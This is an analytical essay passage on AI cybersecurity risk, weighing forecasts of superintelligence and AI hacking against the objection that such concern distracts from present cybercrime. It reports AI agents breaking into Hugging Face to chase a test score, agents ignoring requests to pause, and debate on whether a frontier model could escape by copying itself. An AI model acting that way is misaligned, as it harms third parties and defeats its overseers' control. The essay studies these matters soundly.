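Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that "superintelligence" has a precise meaning. They argue that nobody can define intelligence well enough to rank species on a single scale, let alone measure how far an AI might exceed humans on it. They prefer to talk about power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have far more power than their distant ancestors did, with much the same brains, because they have better tools.

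They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable without limit. But they deny that capability has to turn into power, because people can restrict what an AI can access, monitor it, and build systems that shut down safely when something goes wrong. They also think an AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them. That comparison suits Google, whose engineers have excellent AI, much better than it suits a small hospital.

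Their essay makes some testable predictions. They expect few real-world tasks in which AI far outperforms people, as it does in chess. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right about persuasion, that limit would not prevent most phishing, because an employee who types a password into a fake page usually thinks the request is genuine. Finding software flaws also seems closer to chess than to forecasting an election. The weaknesses AI found in encryption in 2026 suggest that human experts were not near the limit of what could be found in that field.

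In light of the events of 2026, the weakest part of the essay is its account of how an AI would get access to anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor write that an organisation would first make the AI prove itself on less important work, so an AI that pursued its instructions in absurd ways would fail early. That fairly describes how a hospital buys software. But Hugging Face had never given OpenAI's agents any responsibility when they broke in, in absurd pursuit of a test score.

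In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, but they think people have coped with this kind of change before. Fuzzers and similar tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, anybody could download them, and defenders ended up relying on them. They admit that early internet attacks completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, that AI might do so again, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk. The comparison with fuzzers is also incomplete, because a fuzzer can find a way to crash a program, but a person has to turn the crash into an attack and then work through the rest of the network. AISI's tests show that the best models can now do both.

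Security experts disagree about whether an AI could escape and survive. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, thinks people could not unplug a frontier model after its release because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that the best models need machines that are "functionally supercomputers" and exist almost only in data centres. He put the chance of such a model escaping and running in the wild at zero.

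Tait's argument about hardware is strong, but I think zero is too low. Data centres have flaws of their own, and the best open-weight models, which are only months behind, already run on machines their developers do not control. An AI can also do harm without copying itself, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

### Attacks that decide nothing

Even an attacker who can break into any system may not achieve much that lasts. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that an act of war has to be violent, serve as a means to an end, and have a political purpose. He knew of no cyberattack that met all three conditions, and he classed cyberattacks as sabotage, espionage and subversion. Erik Gartzke's *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) adds that the damage from a cyberattack is usually temporary, so the attacking state gains little unless its soldiers can exploit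 the damage before the victim recovers.

The attack on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015 is a good example of this. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers, and engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand.

Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that hackers find it hard to be fast, do a lot of damage and control the effects all at once, because they have to work secretly inside a system that somebody else owns. Improving one of these usually worsens the others.

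AI might ease this trade-off by making attacks faster without making them weaker. Control seems harder to improve, since some of the agents in the July attack ignored requests to pause. Maschmeyer's argument is more reassuring about war than about accidents, because a government that wants concessions from a rival needs enough control to keep an attack from spreading to its own banks. That risk may deter a criminal gang much less, and it may not deter an undirected AI at all.

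These three scholars studied human attackers, whose victims could repair damage faster than the attackers could cause it. A much stronger attacker might reverse that, but anyone who predicts this has to explain how. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* argues that many accounts of AI and war leave out this explanation. It calls *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated AI research quickly leads to superintelligence, a "speculative smorgasbord" of security worries.

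### Thirty-five years of "cyber Pearl Harbor"

People have been predicting a catastrophic cyberattack for a long time. *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Lawson and Middleton, 2019) traces its title phrase through American debate from 1991 to 2016. The phrase kept roughly the same meaning, a surprise attack on essential services that causes physical destruction. Government officials gave most of the warnings, which were often vague about who would attack, and journalists mostly repeated them without asking for evidence.

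In C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), Lawson and Middleton note that Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, had been warning of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since at least 2012 and was still doing so. Russia's interference in the 2016 election looked nothing like the predicted disaster. Lawson and Middleton agree that the security of power and water systems is a real problem, but they object that the forecasts got the form of the attack wrong.

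Some people have also stretched the phrase to cover actual events, including the theft of personnel records from a US government agency and the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which spread through a software company's updates. A Cato Institute analysis objects that neither caused anything like the death and destruction the phrase implies. If every large theft of data counts as a Pearl Harbor, no one can ever show that the warning was wrong.

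The absence of such a catastrophe since 1991 does not show that the risk is low. If the chance had been 8% every year, there would still have been about a one in 20 chance of getting through 35 years without one. The record alone therefore cannot quite rule out a risk of 8% a year, which would mean a 57% chance of at least one catastrophe in the next ten years. It does rule out a much higher constant risk, because at one in three a year, the chance of 35 years without a catastrophe would have been less than one in a million. Anyone who now forecasts a risk of one in three a year therefore has to explain what has changed.

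Listeners learn nothing from a warning that officials repeat every year whatever the evidence. A new warning deserves more attention if it is based on something that was not true in earlier years. Many of the 2026 warnings are, because the people giving them can point to models that take over whole test networks unaided.

Other recent warnings have the same faults as older ones. Johnson describes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raises the possibility that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of taking over the entire internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, said this was "not a credible warning" because it did not explain how the agents would break in or how the botnet would survive and escape the police. The warning is also hard to check, because if no such botnet exists by September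 2027, Amodei can still say that one could have been built.

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne similarly criticizes people who move from "AI can hack everything" to "AI can control everything" to "AI will kill us all". Each claim needs its own argument, and the tests and attacks of 2026 are mostly evidence about the first.

### When superintelligence might arrive

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts on November 10, 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the best human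 experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. That is close to this field's usual definition of superintelligence, and the tasks would presumably include hacking.

The most important evidence Lifland and colleagues cite is one estimate by METR, whose researchers judged that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches 2^0.8. Three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

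But METR's range for the total speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. The same conversion gives a speed-up due to AI of 1.2 to 2.4 times. At 1.2, the case for such a large change of forecast would be much weaker.

They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. One extends the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, and gives July or September 2027. Another extends the trend in staff's own estimates of how much AI raises their productivity, and gives mid-2028. A third extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated, and gives late 2027. When they keep only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate, their full model gives a median of February 2027, though the date is later if they also require a slower pace in May 2026.

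The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems. Much of the data concerns one company, and some of it comes from that company's staff. Several of the dates also depend on METR's estimate, so an error in that estimate would shift all of them. Lifland and colleagues admit that their earlier model was wrong and that they could not establish why. They also want a pause in AI development, which is a reason to compare their forecast with forecasts from people who don't.

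The group's forecasts have changed a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for AI replacing a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Frequent changes can be a sign of honesty, since forecasters should respond to evidence, but someone whose dates move by more than a year in a few months should not be very confident in the latest ones.

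Kokotajlo has a good record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reviews his 2021 forecast of the next five years and finds it mostly right. Two of the mistakes were events that came sooner than he expected: American limits on chip exports to China, and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy. He also expected a rise in AI-made propaganda that had not appeared when the review came out in 2025. The reviewer helped write *AI 2027*, so a less friendly judge might have found more mistakes.

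In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo debated the researcher Ege Erdil, who expects the full automation of work to come later, with a median date of 2040. Yet Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. Both said that the gap between their forecasts was not huge and that society needs a plan either way.

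Sceptics now forecast much earlier dates than they once did. In one survey of AI researchers from around 2017, most thought it more likely than not that AI would exceed people at every task the survey covered within fifty years, so by the late 2060s. Erdil's 2040 now counts as a late date. He could still be right that the most dramatic forecasts are too early. The writer Ramez Naam also argues that no intelligence explosion is imminent, according to Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, though Smith doubts that the explosion is the right thing to argue about. At the other extreme, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

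AI could become superhuman at hacking before it masters everything else, so a median forecast date for full automation is probably too late for a water company to plan around.

### How much damage lesser AI might do

Other forecasts do not depend on superintelligence. Attar and Habib (2026), in *Current Efforts Aren’t Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus*, write that Bridgewater, the hedge fund where they work, is managing money on the assumption that there is a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing attack" within a year. They report that the number of zero-days among the flaws that the US government lists as under attack has doubled since the release of the first open-source models that were good at hacking. The average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation has also fallen, from a month to 11 days. They expect AI to write so much new code that flaws appear faster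 than people can fix them.

These trends support the view that attacks will increase, but they are not enough to produce the one-in-three estimate, which also depends on a judgment about how many more attacks it would take to destabilise an economy. Bridgewater's own description of attackers gives some reason to doubt the estimate, because Attar and Habib say that people still direct most AI attacks, although they expect that to change soon. An investor may also sensibly act on a higher probability than its best guess, because being unprepared for a crash costs more than preparing for one that never comes.

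A single forecast of this kind is hard to score. If a sceptic gave a 3% chance, a destabilising attack by November 2027 would favour Bridgewater's forecast by 11 to 1, while no such attack by then would favour the sceptic's by less than 1.5 to 1. People could also disagree about whether an attack was "economically destabilising", since some would count a week without card payments and others would not.

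Bridgewater's figure also appears in VandeHei and Allen (2026), *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, an Axios column based on conversations with more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and security. All of them expected constant, increasingly sophisticated and highly disruptive attacks over the next 18 months. The best case they described was regular outages and small scares, such as losing access to a bank for a day.

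VandeHei and Allen say their column is not a forecast, and it does not work well as one. Its 50 sources read the same reports and talk to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 50 independent judgments would be. Some also sell security services, including the head of the contractor Booz Allen, who urged everyone to take precautions now. The column's best case would be hard to distinguish from a bad year of hurried patching, which VandeHei and Allen think caused most of November's outages. The sources' unanimity is still some evidence, because they disagree about almost everything else in AI, and their private warnings may rest on intelligence they cannot publish.

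An earlier forecast has begun to look right. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), three well-known security experts, Kevin Mandia, Alex Stamos and Morgan Adamski, said in March 2026 that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them and that the next two years would favour attackers. The flood of patches in the autumn fits the first claim, but the second can't be fully judged until the two years end in March 2028.

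| Forecaster | Event | Chance or date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same event | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Bridgewater | Economically destabilising attack | One in three by November 2027 |
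| Leaders interviewed by Axios | Constant, highly disruptive attacks | Expected by May 2028, no probability given |

The forecasts of superintelligence in the first four rows could all be wrong even if the forecasts of damage in the last two are right. Open-weight models a few months behind the best could cause a banking crisis in 2027 even if nobody builds a superintelligence this century. Or a superintelligence could arrive in 2028 and its developer could keep it contained and use it to repair software. News reports often combine the two kinds of forecast, which makes the damage sound more certain and superintelligence sound closer than the forecasters think.

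### Scoring a forecast from 2018

Forecasts from eight years ago are easier to judge. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) followed a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 and describes how people might use AI to attack others. Its 26 authors included Yampolskiy, Garfinkel, Dafoe and Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI. It covers only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or was plausible within five years, by early 2023. It gives no probabilities, and many of its predictions are examples in brackets, so any score depends on how strictly one reads them.

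| What they expected | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cheap attacks tailored to many victims | Came true |
| Impersonation with synthetic speech | Came true |
| Automated hacking of software flaws | Came true, later than the five years |
| Attacks on the weaknesses of AI systems | Partly true |
| Targeted propaganda and manipulated videos | Came true, with disputed effects |
| Crashing self-driving vehicles | No well-documented attack |
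| Swarms of thousands of tiny drones | No known attack |
| Attacks that are "difficult to attribute" | Too vague to score |

Synthetic speech was the first of the predicted threats to appear. In 2019, an insurer reported that criminals had imitated an executive's voice to steal about €220,000 from a British energy company. Tailored attacks took longer. Language models that could write a convincing personal email reached the public with ChatGPT in November 2022, three months before the five-year forecast period ended.

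Automated hacking came even later. In 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to do most of the work in a campaign. According to *Mythos, Measured* (2026), a brief by Hexaware, a technology company that sells related services, Google discovered a criminal zero-day exploit in May 2026 that AI had apparently helped to develop. The exploit got around two-factor authentication, the extra code that many people enter after a password. On a generous reading, the prediction was still timely, since DARPA's contest had demonstrated automatic hacking in 2016.

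Brundage and colleagues named adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool an AI) and poisoned training data as ways to attack AI systems. Researchers have demonstrated both many times. But attackers have found it easier to hide instructions in the text a model reads, a method that barely made sense before language models could follow instructions.

The prediction about attribution shows why vague forecasts are hard to score. Anthropic traced the 2025 campaign to a state-sponsored group, but OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Someone could cite either case to call the prediction right or wrong, because Brundage and colleagues did not say how difficult attribution would become, or for whom.

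Both forecasts that clearly missed were about attacks that needed physical machinery. Any criminal with a laptop can use AI to write emails, but somebody has to build, transport and launch a thousand drones. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. It also suggests that forecasts of stolen data deserve more trust than forecasts of wrecked power stations, though two misses are limited evidence.

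Brundage and colleagues also deliberately limited their forecast to people or organisations that set out to harm others, so it doesn't cover the break-ins by OpenAI's agents. Anyone in 2018 who treated attacks by people as realistic and attacks by AI on its own as speculative would have failed to foresee some of the most surprising events of 2026. But Brundage and colleagues were right to expect AI to play a central role in security well before it could outperform people at everything.

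### Do AI companies exaggerate the danger?

An AI company that calls its product dangerous is also saying that it is powerful. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it, and released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Many people remembered this when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Michigan Public's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026), Anthropic said the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and the company believed the model could "reshape cybersecurity".

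Hardly anybody outside Anthropic could check its claims about Mythos. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, guessed that the model was "probably not as bad as they say", and quoted a friend in security who asked under what conditions it had found the flaws and how much people had helped. Jericho (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos and the dark reality no one is talking about*, pointed out that AI models invent flaws, so somebody has to check each one they report. In WashU's *Managing Mythos* (2026), a researcher named Zhang said that existing defences can make a flaw hard to exploit even after an attacker finds it.

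Critics also questioned how much of the achievement was due to the model. A model does this work inside a "harness", ordinary software that gives it tools and controls what it tries next. Schneier writes in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that a company in Prague used a much smaller and cheaper model with a better harness to reproduce the few results that outsiders could verify.

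Some people accused the podcaster Rob Wiblin of spreading exaggerated claims about Mythos. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put the chance that the claims were overstated at 50%. As evidence against the charge, he pointed to security fixes in Firefox, which rose from 25 in January to 423 in April. By his rough count, a better harness and an older Claude model had already raised the monthly figure to about 65 in February and March, and Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of April's fixes. Both the harness and the model seem to have mattered, although Mozilla may also have searched harder.

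In a more direct comparison, the older model produced two fully working exploits for one version of Firefox, and Mythos Preview produced 181. That is strong evidence of a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, if Anthropic gave both models a similar chance. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, reported from its own trial that Mythos Preview was clearly better at combining several flaws into a working demonstration. Epoch AI later agreed about exploitation but was much less sure that the ability to find flaws had jumped too.

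Wiblin also noted that Anthropic had published hashes of its reports on flaws that it had not yet disclosed. A hash is a short code that anyone can calculate from a document, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the code or write a different document that matches it. When Anthropic later publishes a report, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the company had written it by April. This stops a company from inventing its discoveries afterwards, and a bluffing company would have been unwise to publish hashes, but they cannot show that a flaw is serious.

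He did retract his April description of Mythos Preview as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He now thinks it was wrong, because iPhones are very hard to attack remotely and Anthropic had not shown that the model could combine enough flaws to take over a fully updated computer. His retraction suggests that some of the exaggeration came from commentators who claimed more than the company had.

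The argument about the harness does not reduce the danger, because more attackers could get a cheap model that matched Mythos Preview. Despite his doubts, Marcus wrote that AI does not have to be generally intelligent to cause havoc. He also wrote that governments should oversee what companies release, because outsiders cannot tell honest fear from advertising.

A company's commercial motive is a good reason to ignore how it describes its product and look for evidence from people who gain nothing from the sale. There was little such evidence in April. By December it included AISI's tests and the warning from five countries' intelligence agencies, and some of the most alarming facts about OpenAI's agents had embarrassed the company that disclosed them. None of this makes Amodei's warning about the whole internet more credible, since no outside test has produced evidence of anything close to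 that.

### How much of the objection survives

The events of 2026 have made it unreasonable to call serious AI hacking speculative. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, a risk is speculative only if it might be zero. The risk that an AI will break into another organisation without instructions is not zero, because several AIs have already done so. The claim that AI hacking matters only if somebody builds a superintelligence has also proved wrong, and it is now unusual to forecast that superintelligence is decades away.

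A catastrophe caused by an uncontrolled AI is still speculative in their sense. Stealing datasets from Hugging Face is very different from keeping a country's power off for a month, and nobody has shown that an AI can get from the first to the second while defenders respond. Rid's and Gartzke's central observation still holds, since the victims of every publicly known AI attack have recovered. Many warnings also still lack a mechanism, a date and a clear way to be proved wrong, as critics have complained.

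In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk, Narayanan (2026) defended the view of AI as a normal technology "unless and until" some discontinuity comes, such as AI that improves itself. METR's estimate of faster research at Anthropic could be an early sign of such a discontinuity or a temporary burst. If the AI Futures Project is right, it should be obvious which it is by the end of 2027, about one year into the water company's ten-year project.

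## Whether long-range concern distracts from present harms

According to this objection, worrying about superintelligence could do harm by drawing people away from damage that is already happening, even if superintelligence could be a real danger. Consider a water company whose accounts staff get fake invoices every week and some of whose systems are protected only by a password. Even if the company believes the early forecasts, it might do better to spend its money on defending against this year's criminals.

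### Where the objection comes from

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter steered discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds". ("Stochastic Parrots" is the nickname of their 2021 paper criticising large language models.) They listed harms that AI companies were already causing: worker exploitation, data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

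Gebru and colleagues wrote that the letter addressed none of these harms. That criticism is a little unfair, since they also welcomed the letter's proposal for helping people tell synthetic media from real media. They did not discuss cyberattacks.

That May, many leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They argued that if the executives believed their current or next systems might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once. Lazar later co-wrote the paper on military cyber agents, so people who doubt that extinction is urgent can still take AI cyberattacks very seriously.

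The best-known version of this objection is a *Nature* editorial from June 2023, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply by Price (2024), quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors also suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine suits technology companies, because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

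Security specialists have made similar complaints. An essay on Schneier on Security (2023) warned that a dogmatic believer in protecting the far future would sacrifice people's well-being today to prevent a predicted extinction. Jon Abbott, who runs the security company ThreatAware, made a milder point when OpenAI warned in 2025 that its coming models might be capable of dangerous hacking. He agreed that AI was speeding up attacks, but told Infosecurity Magazine that the best defence was still "nailing the fundamentals first" (*OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*).

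### What ordinary cybercrime costs

Americans reported losing $20.877 billion to online crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to the FBI figures in Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of that. People over 60 reported losing about $7.7 billion, up 37%, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

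The FBI also counted AI-related scams separately for the first time. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints and losses of almost $893 million, or about 4% of the total. The real share may well be higher, because victims often can't tell whether AI wrote a message.

Security Point Break (2026) reports more than 3,600 ransomware complaints and losses of $32.3 million, or about $9,000 per complaint. A hospital that lost its records for a week would lose far more than that. The FBI says its ransomware figures are often too low because many victims leave out the cost of downtime and repairs. The figures therefore don't show whether fraud or ransomware does more harm.

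In much of this fraud, a criminal persuades someone to send money without any software failing, so faster patching would not protect a pensioner who puts her savings into a fake investment. Banks can help by acting quickly. In 2025 an FBI team dealt with attempted thefts of $1.16 billion and froze $679 million of that. Few programmes to prepare for superintelligence could produce a comparable figure, which makes them harder to defend in a budget meeting even if they are worthwhile.

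### Three claims in one word

"Distract" can mean that the public cares less about present harms, that money and skilled staff move away from addressing them, or that lawmakers choose the wrong rules. Any of these could happen without the others. For instance, voters might worry about fraud as much as ever while a ministry moves its best security engineers to a superintelligence project.

Each claim is about cause and effect, and critics often skip steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the premises of one version, which are that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, and that this distracts people from addressing the harm AI does now. But ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did increase investment, that would not necessarily reduce attention to AI's harms. The paper treats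 the complaint about technology executives more favorably, and accepts that those who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms.

### Experiments on readers

The best evidence on public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited through Prolific, which supplies participants for online studies, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

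One group of participants read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Another group read about immediate risks, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening texts in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated three things:

- *capability*, meaning whether AI will cause or could cause a harm
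- *likelihood*, meaning how likely the harm is within ten years
- *impact*, meaning how significant the harm would be if it happened

Hoes and Gilardi asked only about capability in their first study. They realised that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so they asked about the two separately in the second study and used all three measures in the third.

The existential headlines did make people take existential risks more seriously. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen:

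| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

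A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant at the usual 5% level by luck. The adjusted P values correct for this.

Six of the seven changes are increases, although only the first is clearly more than chance. The other is a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which just missed significance after the adjustment. This fall is the only possible sign of distraction, and it did not reappear in the larger Study 3. The published figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the Study 3 result, so a small fall is still possible, but one as large as 0.42 is unlikely.

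Participants in Study 3 also rated immediate risks higher than existential ones for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the two about equally for impact. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. A message with so little effect on people seems unlikely to displace their other worries.

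These experiments don't test whether coverage of extinction takes space from coverage of present harms. A newspaper might, for example, run an article about extinction instead of one about fraud. The control group read nothing, so the comparison shows only the effect of reading about extinction rather than nothing about AI. Testing for lost coverage would require comparing people who read the existential headlines with people who read the immediate ones. The participants also answered after a single sitting, and years of coverage might affect them differently. The immediate harms that worried them most were ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses, so the results apply to ransomware only by analogy.

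### Why readers' concern says little about budgets

Someone can rate both fraud and superintelligence nine out of ten as threats, but a hospital with $500,000 for security can't spend the full amount on both. It could cut its fraud training to pay for a study of future AI attackers even if all its staff still rated fraud as a serious threat.

A few people also make the important funding decisions. If ten foundation directors and five ministers moved their money from present harms to future ones, a survey of 4,800 Americans would not show it. The public could also lose interest in ransomware while hospitals spent more on defending against it because their insurers insisted.

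*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence that long-range concern does not distract individuals, but leaves open how it affects funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The paper cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

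### Money and staff

Grants to groups that work on present harms give a partial test of the claim about money. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement and the *Nature* editorial, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. The foundation's support for Gebru's research institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

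Funding for these groups did not collapse when talk of extinction became widespread. But foundations plan grants months ahead, so a drop could have come later, and the groups might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. None of this funding was for protecting hospitals from hackers.

The clearest loss of cybersecurity staff, at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, came from general cuts to the federal government, not from concern about superintelligence. Bhakta (2026), in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*, found the agency still rebuilding in June 2026. The administration had also proposed cutting the agency's budget by $495 million, again for reasons other than superintelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Budget Plan to Cut Nearly 1000 Jobs at Cyber Agency CISA* reports that the White House wanted the agency to refocus on federal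 networks and critical infrastructure, and to get rid of what it called "weaponized rot".

Fear of future AI has also led to funding for ordinary defence. For example, Anthropic's credits for Project Glasswing helped organisations find flaws that any attacker might have exploited.

Skilled people may be scarcer than money. Someone who can build a difficult cyber range for AISI could probably also improve a hospital's defences, but can't do both at once. There seem to be no public figures on how many specialists have moved into work like AISI's or what they would otherwise have done. It is plausible that some hospitals or water companies have cut basic protections to prepare for superintelligence, but no one appears to have studied this systematically.

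### The press

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) suggests that the press has not been preoccupied with existential risk. It analysed 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of them, societal risks such as job losses and political deception in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations and discrimination in 32.9%.

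Their other paper, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), covers six countries and sorts the risks differently. In each country, between 31% and 39% of articles dealt with malicious use, which includes cyberattacks but also disinformation. Privacy and security was one of the two least covered categories. If the press neglected security, most of the competing stories were about other present harms.

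An AI model sorted the articles in both studies. In the 27-country study, it put about 15% of a test sample into plainly wrong categories, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but these errors are unlikely to explain the gap between 7% and 51%. A more serious problem is that the figures cover nearly three years, which could obscure a few weeks in mid-2023 when extinction dominated the front pages and ministers may have been paying the most attention.

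### Lawmakers

Governments' agendas partly support both sides. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks covered extreme dangers, and the fourth covered effects on society, such as threats to democracy and equality. But President Biden's executive order on AI, the main American policy of that autumn, dealt with fraud, bias, privacy and jobs as well as extreme dangers.

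US states have since passed far more laws about present harms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 bills from that year that could affect private companies, 20 of which had passed. Health care and chatbots were among the most common subjects. California and New York also passed bills on the most advanced models, aimed at catastrophes such as large security failures that damage critical infrastructure.

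*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted another 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026. Fourteen of them concerned companion chatbots, while only Illinois was about to join California and New York in regulating frontier AI. The Illinois law adds a requirement for outside audits from 2028, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

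One setback does look like what the critics feared. Many people worried about present harms wanted broad protection against discrimination by algorithms. That protection almost collapsed in 2026, and Colorado greatly weakened the law it had passed two years earlier. But Babwah Brennen suggests that federal pressure may have shaped what the states passed. The states turned mainly to child safety, data centres and consumer protection, which are also present concerns.

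Counting laws is a crude test, because one law on advanced models might take up more of a legislature's time than ten on chatbots. Still, so few of the laws concern superintelligence that it is hard to argue it has taken over the agenda. A better test for cybersecurity would be how many states considered requiring hospitals to patch faster, which the counts don't show.

### Which measures compete

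Whether the two concerns compete depends largely on what people propose to do about them.

| Measure | Against today's criminals | Against much stronger AI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster patching | Helps against known flaws | Helps more, since attackers use flaws sooner | Staff time and some outages |
| Physical login keys | Make most stolen passwords useless | Still help, unless the attacker gets around the login | Modest |
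| Memory-safe languages | Help slowly, as new code replaces old | Remove whole classes of flaw | Programmers' time |
| Phone checks before large payments | Stop some fraud | Help if staff call a number they already know | A few minutes per payment |
| Limits on advanced models | Help little if older models are good enough | May delay attackers by months | Some defenders lose access too |
| Defences against attacks nobody has seen | Perhaps no help | Unknown | Money and scarce experts |

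Login keys are the easiest case, since attackers routinely use stolen passwords. The keys would not have protected the pensioner, because she sent the money herself.

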